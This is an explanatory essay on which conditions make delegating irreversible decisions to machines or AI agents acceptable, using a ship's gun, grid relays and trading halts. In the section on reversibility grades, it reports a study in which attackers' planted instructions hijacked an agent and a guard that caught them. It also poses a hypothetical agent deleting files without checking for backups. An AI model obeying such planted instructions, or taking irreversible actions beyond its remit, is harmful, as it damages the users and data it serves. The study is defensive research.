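# Which operating conditions make delegating irreversible decisions to AI acceptable

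## What is being delegated, and three systems that already act alone

An irreversible decision is one whose main effect nobody can undo, such as shooting down an aircraft, even if someone can pay compensation for it. Delegating a decision means letting a system act without a person approving that particular action. Armed forces, power companies and stock exchanges have delegated drastic actions to machines for decades. Guns on warships fire on incoming missiles, devices in substations disconnect high-voltage lines, and exchanges halt trading across the American stock market when prices fall far enough. Governments and companies now have to decide whether to delegate equally serious decisions to AI systems, and on what conditions.

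The older machines provoke little protest. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries use air defence systems and that the debate over autonomous weapons hardly treats these systems as a problem. Giving AI comparable powers meets more opposition. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before such weapons spread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from a firefight that Ramos's Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009 and makes a soldier's case for human judgment. The US government, however, does not support a ban, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes preparations for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed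 only two months earlier.

Both attitudes can appear in one document. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an American policy proposal, would require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, because people need time to judge. It exempts defences against incoming projectiles, some of which have only milliseconds to respond.

There are two rival explanations for the difference. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, does not object to systems such as the Phalanx ship gun, because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let humans override them. Bode and Watts think this is far too generous. They argue that militaries added automatic functions piece by piece, reducing the operator's job from active control to passive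 watching, and that everybody got used to it without any public decision. If the Campaign is right, the conditions that make a ship's gun acceptable can also be used to judge an AI system. But if long use mainly shows that people adapt, as Bode and Watts's account implies, each condition must first be tested against the record of failures.

Some of the difference may also come from labels. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The British Ministry of Defence has reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and no gun meets that standard. American policy applies it to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The same gun can therefore be autonomous under the American definition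 but only automated under the British one, so it is safer to ask what the machine does and who can stop it than to rely on the label.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false action is one that the system takes when it should not, such as firing at a friendly aircraft. A missed action is one that it should take but does not, such as failing to intercept an incoming missile. PJM's *Relays* (2025), a set of training slides from a company that runs the power grid in part of the eastern United States, uses "security" to mean avoiding false actions and "dependability" to mean operating when the device should. If an engineer enters a wrong setting, the device can act too readily or not at all. Failures can also happen because a technician leaves a link open after a test or mice chew through the control wires.

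Whoever sets the threshold trades one error for the other. A lower threshold makes the machine act on weaker signs, so it misses fewer actions but takes more false ones. A machine that never acts takes no false actions, so a buyer can learn very little from a low count of them alone. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, addresses this in its definition of failure. Minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

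The same directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Possible causes of failure include coding errors, jamming, decoys, operators' mistakes and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. Only some of these are malfunctions, so a weapon can work exactly as built and still take a false action.

### Three arrangements of human control

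The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve each action. The machine may find targets, rank them and time the shot, but a person picks the individual target or a specific group of targets. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. Homing missiles that steer themselves after launch also belong in this category if a person chose their targets. Under the definition of delegation above, an operator who approves each action has not yet delegated the decision to act.

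In supervised mode, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive requires that the operator be able to end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. In unsupervised mode, no one can intervene. Military writers describe the human as "in the loop" when the system needs a person's approval to act, "on the loop" when a person supervises it, and "out of the loop" when there is neither approval nor supervision.

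These arrangements differ less in practice than on paper. Bode and Watts use five levels of control, including one where a program selects the target but needs a person's approval to attack, and another where it attacks unless a person vetoes it within a fixed time. They argue that under the time pressure of air defence, the first works like the second, whatever the manual requires, because the operator has no chance to form a separate opinion. A buyer told that "a human approves every shot" therefore still needs to ask how long that person has to decide and what they can see.

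### A ship's gun, a line relay and a trading halt

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other defences. Its own radars detect objects approaching the ship, and a computer evaluates each one as a possible threat, tracks it, fires, and checks whether the target has been destroyed. The U.S. Navy says the Phalanx performs all of these steps autonomously. General Dynamics (2024), which makes the gun itself, gives a rate of 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, so the faster rate would empty it in about twenty seconds. An engagement lasts seconds. Firing at the wrong target can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, and failing to fire at a missile lets it hit the ship. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an entry in a US military archive, dates the operational tests at sea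 to 1977 and the start of production to 1978.

A protection relay measures voltage and current on a power line and orders the line disconnected, or tripped, when the readings pass limits that engineers set beforehand, typically because of lightning, wind or a tree on the wire. PJM gives the operating time of its high-speed schemes as one cycle of the alternating current, which is a sixtieth of a second in North America. No person supervises the trip. If the relay misses a real fault, equipment stays connected to the fault and generators may lose stability. If it trips a healthy line, the power that line was carrying shifts onto neighbouring lines. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), an order from the American energy regulator, reports that in the blackout of August 2003, relays operating according to their settings tripped a substantial number of lines that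 had no fault. These trips sped the spread of the outage across parts of the Midwest, the Northeast and Ontario.

The trading halt depends on a single number, the fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close. It is usually called a "circuit breaker", but it is unrelated to the switches that disconnect power lines. A fall of 7% stops trading in the whole market for fifteen minutes, and deeper falls trigger further halts. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government page for investors, the halts are meant to stop trading when a severe decline may exhaust the market's liquidity, the supply of people willing to take the other side of a trade. On 9 March 2020, the halt came less than five minutes after trading began (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). It was automatic, so nobody first debated whether the fall warranted it. A needless halt stops investors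 from trading for fifteen minutes, whereas missing a necessary one leaves them trying to sell when there are no buyers.

| | Phalanx ship gun | Line relay | Market-wide trading halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Radar tracks near the ship | Voltage and current on a line | Fall in the S&P 500 since the last close |
| Rule | Programmed threat evaluation | Readings pass a preset limit | Index falls by a preset percentage |
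| Action | Fires until the target is dead | Disconnects the line | Stops all trading for a set time |
| Speed | Seconds | About a sixtieth of a second for fast schemes | At once when the index reaches the limit |
| Human control | Supervised mode | No supervision of the single trip | No approval of the single halt |
| False action | Friendly aircraft shot down | Healthy line lost, neighbours overloaded | Investors locked out without need |
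| Missed action | Missile hits the ship | Damaged equipment, unstable generators | Selling goes on without buyers |

The three systems' actions are not equally irreversible. Operators can reconnect a line and exchanges can reopen, but nobody can bring back an aircraft's crew. Unlike the gun, the relay and the halt mostly switch things off, which usually leaves them safer than before, and this may resolve part of the puzzle. The 2003 blackout shows the limits of that explanation, because each trip removed only one line, yet together the trips helped to black out a region.

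### Written rules and learned behaviour

All three systems follow rules that engineers wrote. The rule may be simple, as with the share index, or a long program, as with the gun, but the engineers can look up what it will do with a given input. Bode and Watts distinguish functions that run through a fixed sequence of steps from those that choose among several programmed courses of action depending on sensor readings. A robot vacuum cleaner is of the second kind, so choosing by sensor doesn't require much intelligence.

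A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. To build one that recognises boats, developers show it many labelled pictures, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. No engineer writes a rule for telling boats from barges. The developers find out how the system distinguishes them by testing it, and a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include. ARI describes a hypothetical naval officer whose screen shows a 94 percent confidence score for an enemy attack craft. She has no time to ask whether the training data contained that class of hull seen from that angle, and she cannot tell from the score.

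The effects of changing a learned system are also harder to trace. An engineer who changes one limit on a relay can work out which situations the change affects, but retraining a learned system can shift its responses in situations nobody was trying to change. The Congressional Research Service notes that US weapons policy requires a system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning.

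A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself through tools such as files, accounts and websites. It departs further from the old pattern because engineers have only an incomplete list of the dangerous actions it could take, whereas they knew the relay's one drastic action before they installed it. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a server. The agent can delete files, move them, change who has access or write to a colleague, in any order. A deletion is irreversible if no backup exists, and the agent may not have checked for one.

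This could invalidate the whole comparison. If people were right to accept the older systems because those systems had a readable rule tied to one known action, then fifty years of ship guns are not a precedent for an agent that has neither.

The break between fixed-rule and learned systems may be less clean. The settings of the 2003 relays caused trouble even though they were readable. Engineers could have looked up what each relay would do, but they did not foresee what the relays would do together. Bode and Watts add that fixed-sequence and sensor-driven functions cause much the same difficulties for the people supervising them, because both make the system more complex. Engineers can also confine a learned system. A trained classifier that can only output "trip" or "do not trip", with a written limit on how often it may trip, is much more like a relay than an agent. Learning may also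 reduce some errors. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

The older systems can show which properties mattered when a machine got a drastic decision right or wrong, although they can't show that AI as a class is trustworthy. We can then check a particular AI system for those properties, and it will have some but not others.

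### The order of the checks

Someone who has to judge such a system can take the properties in this order:

1. Cost of errors: what a false action and a missed action each destroy, and whether anybody can restore it.
2. Environment closure: how far engineers know in advance every situation the system can meet, and how far its rule covers them.
3. Target clarity: how reliably the sensors tell the thing to be acted on from everything else they pick up.
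4. Time and the human alternative: how long the decision window is, from the first usable warning to the moment when acting is too late, and whether a person could do better within it.
5. Limits on damage: what keeps a wrong action from repeating or spreading, above all when many systems act at once.
6. Evidence: how much is known about the system's reliability, and under which conditions.
7. Authority: who permits its use, and who answers for the result.

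The harm a wrong decision would cause comes first because it determines how strict the other conditions must be. A mistaken trading halt wastes a quarter of an hour, so a rough measure of market distress is good enough even if it is occasionally wrong. The same error rate would be intolerable in a ship's gun.

An early failure can make the later checks pointless. If the environment is open, a good test record describes situations that the system may never meet again, and collecting more of the same record does not help. If the sensors cannot distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft, responding faster only makes a mistaken shot happen sooner. If a person could decide as well in the time available, the case for delegating is weak however reliable the machine is. Narrowing the task may fix a failed check. For example, a gun that may fire only at fast objects coming straight at the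 ship has an easier task than one that must sort all the traffic in the sky. But the narrower system is a different system, so the assessment has to start again from the first check.

A Department of Defense exemption follows something like this order. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The directive waives this for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases, as long as they select materiel targets and intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. The local setting stands in for a check on closure, the materiel targets for checks on clarity and the harm from a mistake, the time-critical attack for a check on whether a human alternative exists, and the operator for a check on whether damage is limited.

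Nobody ought to build such a weapon without permission, but the double approval suggests that the first permission covers only development. Officials who sign at that stage are allowing engineers to find out whether the weapon works, and nobody can yet have the evidence that would justify using it.

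## Work out what each error costs and whether it can be undone

A system can choose sensibly between acting and holding back only if someone has quantified the harm of acting wrongly and of wrongly holding back. Those two values and the probability that the target is real determine when acting is the better choice.

### The action threshold

Suppose an air defence battery picks up an object that is either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Let p be the probability that it is a missile, F the cost of a false action and M the cost of a missed one, with both costs in the same unit. If the battery fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, the expected loss is pM. Firing is better when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM, and rearranging gives the action threshold:

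p > F / (F + M)

If a false action would kill the two crew of a friendly jet and a missed action would kill 28 people on the ground, the threshold is 2/30, or about 7%. When the probability that the object is a missile is 10%, the battery should fire, although it would be firing at its own side nine times out of ten, because holding fire would kill 2.8 people on average and firing would kill 1.8. If the object might be an airliner carrying 290 people instead of the jet, the threshold rises to 290/318, or about 91%, even though the missile and the weapon are the same.

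Doctors face the same choice. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses a formula for the treatment threshold from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and B is the net benefit of treating someone who does. The two formulas are identical if F replaces H and M replaces B.

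M is only the damage that acting would prevent, so a less effective weapon requires stronger evidence to justify firing. If the battery stops half the missiles it fires at, M falls from 28 to 14 and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the cost. Suppose only half of all incoming missiles would hit anyone. An engineer can account for this either by defining p as the probability that the object is a missile and halving M, or by defining p as the probability that the object is a missile that will hit someone and leaving M unchanged. If the engineer uses the second definition and also halves M, the same risk is discounted twice and the system will fire too rarely.

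The formula also gives every life the same weight, but the people who set thresholds may not. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient weight the harms of treatment differently from the harms of the disease, and a weapons crew could make the same kind of adjustment. If it counted each airline passenger as a tenth of one of its own members, it would replace 290 with 29 in the formula and fire at a probability of 51%. Someone reviewing a threshold should therefore ask how each group's losses were weighted, especially when a missed action would harm the operator and a mistaken one would harm strangers.

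Few clinicians use the formula, partly because its thresholds look implausible next to those at which doctors actually treat patients. Perhaps the doctors are wrong, or the formula's inputs leave out something they care about, such as regret at having caused the harm themselves. I expect many officers would balk at 7% too. Their reluctance would be a reason to recheck F and M, but it wouldn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

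### What waiting is worth

The threshold assumes that no more information is coming. Often more is coming, and then delaying the action is different from giving it up.

Economists worked this out for decisions about land. If a government clears a forest for farming, it can't get the old forest back, but if it leaves the forest standing, it can still clear it next year, when it may know more about what the forest contains. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the idea that being able to wait has a value of its own, now called option value or quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis tests whether clearing now is better than preserving the forest for good, but when waiting is possible, clearing now must also be better than waiting.

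The same reasoning applies to a software agent that finds a storage volume nobody seems to use. There is a 90% chance that nobody needs it, in which case deleting it gains 10. If someone does need it, deleting it loses 200. Waiting a week loses 1 and reveals whether anyone needs it.

| Choice | Unneeded (90%) | Needed (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
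| Wait a week, then delete only if unneeded | +9 | −1 | +8 |
| Copy it first, then delete now | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

Deleting the volume now isn't worth the risk, even though it would be the right decision nine times out of ten. Under the threshold formula, with F at 200 and M at 10, the agent would need to be about 95% sure. Keeping the volume permanently is safe but gives up the likely gain from deleting it, while waiting preserves nearly all of that gain.

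*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) expresses option value as the difference between two averages. The first is the average result when the decision-maker learns first and then picks the better action, which here is 9 before subtracting the cost of waiting a week. The second is the best average result available without learning, which here is 0, from keeping the volume. The difference is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn, but it can be zero or smaller than the cost of the delay. In this case, waiting a week is better than deleting now whenever the chance that somebody needs the volume exceeds one in 200.

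Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only because it brings information and leaves the choice open. If the agent waits a week and nobody answers its question, it has lost 1 and gained no information. If the owner answers half the time and the agent keeps the volume otherwise, the expected result drops from 8 to 3.5. A rule that only makes an agent pause before deleting anything may bring no information.

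The last row of the table assumes no loss from making a copy and a loss of 5 from restoring it. Making a copy and deleting immediately is then better than waiting, because the agent makes the deletion mostly reversible instead of trying to guess better. When a copy is easy to make, making one is the obvious first step.

### When inaction cannot be undone either

None of this applies neatly to missile defence. The forest argument works because a forest left standing can still be cleared later. Holding fire until the missile lands is a missed action that cannot be undone, and the deaths it causes are as permanent as those from shooting down the jet.

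The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait, but warming may also be irreversible, and it continues while governments wait. The decision tree then has to include both kinds of permanent loss, and delay is no longer the default answer.

Suppose, in the earlier example of the jet and the 28 people, that the object has a 30% chance of being a missile. Firing now would lose 1.4 expected lives, and never firing would lose 8.4. If ten more seconds of tracking would settle what the object is, waiting is better only if it reduces the chance of stopping a real missile by less than about 17 percentage points. If the identification comes after the decision window has closed, waiting loses the full 8.4. With an airliner in place of the jet, firing now would lose 203 expected lives, so waiting is better even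 if it removes any chance of stopping a missile. A few seconds inside the window can therefore be very valuable, but waiting is not always the cautious choice.

Reversibility cannot explain why people accept all three of the older machines. People automated the ship's gun even though both of its possible errors are permanent, unlike a tripped line or a halted market.

The difference in harm between the two kinds of error also explains how readily each machine acts. A needless halt or trip usually does much less harm than a missed one, so the exchange and the relay can act on crude evidence. The gun can fire on weak evidence where the worst mistake would do much less harm than losing the ship.

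But the asymmetry doesn't explain why a machine rather than a person may make the decision. An officer with the same evidence, weighing the same harms, ought to use the same threshold. The asymmetry also depends on the situation, not on the machine. The gun's threshold moved from 7% to 91% once an airliner was involved, and thresholds on a power grid can shift in a similar way. Suppose a missed trip does 50 units of harm and, on a quiet day, a false trip does 1. The relay should act at a probability of about 2%. On a day when the neighbouring lines are close to their limits, a false trip might do 200 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 80%. An ordinary relay has the same setting on both days, which contributed to the blackout of August 2003.

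### Attempts to grade actions by reversibility

Designers of software agents have nevertheless built several schemes around reversibility. An agent can take too many different actions for anyone to estimate F and M for each one, and a label such as "can be undone" looks like a workable substitute.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four kinds: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. The paper traces its approach to the "saga pattern", a 1987 database method in which each step of a long transaction has a matching step that repairs it. It proves that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what its user now wants, better planning cannot fully satisfy the user. Only different tools or a different order of steps could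 have helped.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published the most developed scheme in November 2026. It has five classes, each with a default policy:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example from their registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | Read a change waiting in a code archive |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Save a new version of some code |
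| R2, compensable | A known step gives an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Close a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery and compensation are both impossible | Never act autonomously | Overwrite database records |

Their conditions for exact restoration are that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can put it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Having an undo button is therefore not enough, and a log of changes may meet only the first condition.

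Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, but the labels were less settled than they appear in the table. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 he rated, 75 kept their class and 67 moved to a more serious one. Only one of the 31 tools labeled R1 (restorable) before the review kept that label. The only reviewer was a co-author, so the review can't show which labels are correct, but it does show how easily someone can believe an action is restorable and then change their mind after thinking about who might have seen the result.

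They next replayed 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where each policy would have stopped to ask a person. In 29 runs where an attacker's planted instructions had hijacked the agent, they could link the attack to a particular action. A simple rule of asking before any action that writes something caught 18 of these attacks, while their guard caught all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

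This apparently large gain for almost no extra work came mainly from tracking what the agent had already done, and the five classes contributed little. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any later message to an unapproved destination as R4, and it counts visiting a web page as a way for data to leak out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard again caught only 18 attacks. A replay also can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

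The recovery tests are more useful for someone deciding whether to trust an undo command. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the colleague's paragraph, but it left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. In a database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row. Dropping the table deleted that row too, but because this returned the database to exactly its earlier state, a check that compared only "before" and "after" would have recorded a perfect recovery.

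Other failures depended on circumstances that a label would probably leave out. In Git, the program many developers use to keep versions of their code, the standard undo worked for an ordinary saved version but lost information during a merge. In the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box. All three browsers lost text typed in a richer editor.

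### A grade for one error only

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) score each step from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could reverse it, give a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, and block anything below 0.80. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Performance improved in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and industry. Four of the weaker models did better on airline tasks, but the performance of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in retail.

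Kang and colleagues note that these scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the gate may have stopped some damage that the test did not count. Still, I think the threshold formula suggests a likely reason for the drop. Whether an action can be undone affects F, the cost of acting wrongly, but not M. A customer who places an order wants a permanent result, so an agent that refuses all permanent actions will fail that customer however good its evidence is.

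The software security framework in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, July 2026) uses five criteria rather than a single score: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong, whether and how fast someone can undo it, how the time available to decide compares with the time a competent person needs, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. Together they set the highest permissible level on a scale from L0, where a person does the work, to L4, where the machine acts and people are told afterwards, if at all.

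For L4, an action must be quick to undo, low in consequence, independently checkable and hard for an adversary to influence. At L3, a machine acts within limits that a person set in advance, while someone watches and can stop it. This level is for actions that fail one of the L4 conditions, and for urgent actions that are either easy to undo or easy to check. At L2, a person must approve each case. This applies when the consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review. At L1, the machine only advises. This applies when nobody can check its answer independently and either the stakes or the exposure to attack is high. The same action can belong to different levels depending on the circumstances. For example, cutting a live server off from the network is L3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise L2.

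Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". The storage volume example supports this, since a copy reduced a possible loss of 200 to a loss of 5. The ship's gun is harder to place in his framework. There is no time for approval, which rules out L2, and Ghanem says the choice in such cases is between L3 and no automation. His assignment rule would allow L3 for the gun if there were an independent check of the target, but his definition of L3 covers only "reversible, bounded-consequence actions", and shooting at an aircraft is neither reversible nor bounded in its consequences. Read strictly, the framework would require the navy to leave the gun off and accept the risk of a missile strike.

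He acknowledges that the framework is for software and that physical systems, where undoing is often impossible, need separate treatment. A second gap also matters for software. His "consequence" is the harm done if the action is wrong, so it again measures F. The harm from failing to act is included only indirectly, through urgency and a remark that delay can help an attacker. A buyer who uses the five criteria should add M as a sixth.

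### Where the grades break down

A reversibility grade can mislead even as a measure of F alone, most simply when it treats compensation as undoing. A correction compensates for a mistaken email, but the recipients have still read the first message. A bank that wrongly blocks a customer's card can unblock it and pay for the train they missed, but they have still missed it. Waghmare and Sufi accept that compensable actions can do serious harm before anyone compensates for them.

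The schemes also disagree widely about the email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve classes run from reading data to creating further agents, calls messages to outsiders "hard to reverse". Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4. Each may be right about some emails, because whether a mistake can be undone depends on what the email contains as well as on the class of action. A second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't make a customer's medical history private again once a stranger has received it.

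Human approval doesn't change the grade either. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether someone must authorise an action is a choice about oversight, while whether it can be undone depends on the tool and how practical it is to reverse what was done. Approving a payment can make an error less likely, but it doesn't make the payment any easier to recover.

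Steps that are each reversible can also add up to something irreversible. Suppose an agent deletes three copies of a file one after another. It could undo either of the first two deletions by restoring from a remaining copy, but the third is final. A grade assigned in advance to "delete one copy" wouldn't reflect this difference. Kang and colleagues' system reassesses the current state at every turn, so it could catch the last deletion if somebody had written that condition into its rules. Several agents deleting copies at the same moment would be harder to catch, since each could see that other copies still existed. Hsu and colleagues describe a related problem in finance, where one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, and together they do something that none of them could do alone.

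*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled agent actions appeared irreversible when Anthropic's model Claude classified them. This offers limited reassurance because the study looked at each action in isolation and could not follow how steps combined. And if an agent takes a few hundred actions in a long task, even 0.8% would mean an average of two or three permanent ones.

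*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step restricts every later correction. Zhai and colleagues suggest putting such steps as late as the work allows, so that the user has time to notice a mistake while it is still easy to correct. Ordering won't help with damage that builds up from many small losses, which would need something like a limit on the total irreversible harm a system may cause.

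The hardest case is a reversible act with irreversible effects. Suppose a relay trips a line that feeds a hospital. An operator can undo the trip within minutes by closing the switch, but if the hospital's emergency generator fails to start, a patient on a ventilator may die in that time. Waghmare and Sufi try to cover such cases by grading consequences as well as the visible change, and they grade interruptions of service and changes to physical things R3 or higher. But to apply that rule, an engineer has to know what the line feeds, because the grade for "disconnect a line" depends on it. F is small for a line to an empty warehouse, large for one to a hospital, and larger still when the hospital's generator is away for repair.

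## Check that the environment is closed: grid protection relays

Whether an engineer knows about the hospital at the end of a power line is a question of environment closure, the second check. A task is closed if it passes three tests:

1. Engineers can list everything the system can receive as input.
2. Known laws link each input to the right action.
3. One body controls changes to the surroundings, so that the list and the laws stay true.

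A ticket barrier at a railway station nearly passes all of these tests. It reads a limited set of tickets, the fare table specifies which ones open the gate, and the railway reprograms the barriers before it sells a new kind of ticket.

Among machines that take drastic action, protection relays look like the best candidates because they have few inputs, the physics is more than a century old, and regulators oversee the companies that own them. The inputs are indeed few, but large blackouts have exposed problems with relying on the physics and the oversight.

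### How a distance relay locates a fault

Long high-voltage lines commonly have distance relays, which divide the voltage at their end of the line by the current flowing into it. The result is the impedance, in ohms, which measures how strongly the circuit opposes the current. Each kilometre of line adds about the same impedance, so during a short circuit the reading shows how far away the fault is. On a line with 50 ohms from end to end, a short circuit halfway along gives a reading of about 25 ohms. If few power stations are running, voltage and current are both lower, but their ratio hardly changes.

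Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones, each with its own delay. These are typical settings, applied to the 50-ohm line:

| Zone | Reach | Reach in ohms | Added delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the line | 40 | None | Clear faults on this line at once |
| 2 | About 120% of the line | 60 | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | Cover the far end of this line |
| 3 | Beyond the end of the next line | 122 | 1 to 2 seconds | Back up the next line's relay if it fails |

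Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a measurement error of a few percent could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line, and its delay gives the next line's own relay time to act first. Zone 3 is needed only when another device has failed, so it waits longest and reaches furthest.

Many faults on overhead lines are brief. Lightning, for example, can start an arc between a wire and its tower, and the arc goes out once the current stops. Automatic equipment therefore reconnects the line after a short pause, a step called reclosing. If the fault is still there, the relay trips again and the line stays off until someone has dealt with it. Like the week's wait before deleting a storage volume, the pause reveals whether the problem is permanent, and it does little harm provided the rest of the grid can manage without the line in the meantime.

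### Buying fewer errors with more relays

Changing a single relay's settings usually trades missed trips for needless ones. Adding relays can reduce both.

Suppose a relay misses 1% of real faults and trips in 1% of the disturbances that don't require a trip. If two such relays make independent errors and either can disconnect the line, a fault is missed only when both relays miss it, so missed trips fall to 0.01%. Needless trips almost double, to 1.99%. If both relays must agree before the line is disconnected, missed trips rise to 1.99% and needless trips fall to 0.01%. With three independent relays and a majority vote, each kind of error falls to about 0.03%.

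Extra relays only help if their errors are independent. They protect against a broken sensor or a loose wire, but if the rule itself is wrong for the situation, three relays that apply it to the same voltage and current will make the same mistake.

### A healthy line with the reading of a faulty one

Heavy load can cause exactly that mistake. For the three wires of a power line, the impedance at the relay is

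Z = V² / S

where V is the voltage between two wires in kilovolts and S is the power flowing, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A 345 kV line carrying 1,000 MVA gives a reading of 345²/1,000, or about 119 ohms. Now suppose that neighbouring lines have gone out of service. This line has to carry 1,500 MVA, and the voltage has sagged to 90% of normal, or 310.5 kV. The reading drops to 310.5²/1,500, about 64 ohms. The power has risen by half, but the impedance has nearly halved, because the voltage enters the formula squared.

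A distance relay also measures the angle by which the current lags behind the voltage. The lag is around 85 degrees in a short circuit on such a line, and often 30 degrees or less under ordinary load. Many relays use a circular zone that reaches furthest at the fault angle and less far at others. For the zone 3 in the table, the reach at 30 degrees is 122 × cos(85° − 30°), or about 70 ohms, so the overloaded line's 64 ohms is inside the zone. Zones 1 and 2 reach only 23 and 34 ohms at that angle, so neither responds.

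The zone 3 timer starts. An overload can easily last longer than the two-second delay, and when it does, the relay trips a line that has no fault. That line's power moves to neighbouring lines, and their readings fall too.

Engineers can cut away the part of the zone where heavy load falls. But a short circuit through a tree or a long arc also has a smaller impedance angle than a clean one, so the cut makes the relay more likely to miss a real fault. The relay falls short on the second test because the correct impedance can be calculated from any voltage and current, but it doesn't always determine whether tripping is the right action.

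### 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 began with failures at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the investigation by NERC, which coordinates grid reliability in North America. FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 14:14, and its operators did not suspect this for more than 90 minutes. At 15:05, a 345 kV line touched a tree that the company had allowed to grow too close, and tripped. Two more 345 kV lines tripped in the same way. The power they had carried shifted to smaller lines around Cleveland and Akron, which began to fail, and then to a 345 kV line called Sammis-Star.

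NERC concluded that after the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57, the installed protection and controls would have had difficulty stopping the cascade, if they could have stopped it at all. In a course for engineers that draws on the investigation, Layton explains that many of the key lines that tripped between then and 16:10:38 had impedance relays, which were responding to overloads, not faults. The relays worked so fast that they helped spread the failure beyond Ohio. The blackout affected more than 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, according to the blog post *NERC* (2026).

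It would be unfair to say the relays caused the blackout. NERC used "cause" only for conditions that were each necessary for the blackout and together sufficient, and all the causes it found were things people and organisations had done or failed to do before the Sammis-Star line tripped. It listed the long-reaching zone 3 relays separately, as something to investigate, because changes to them might slow a future cascade.

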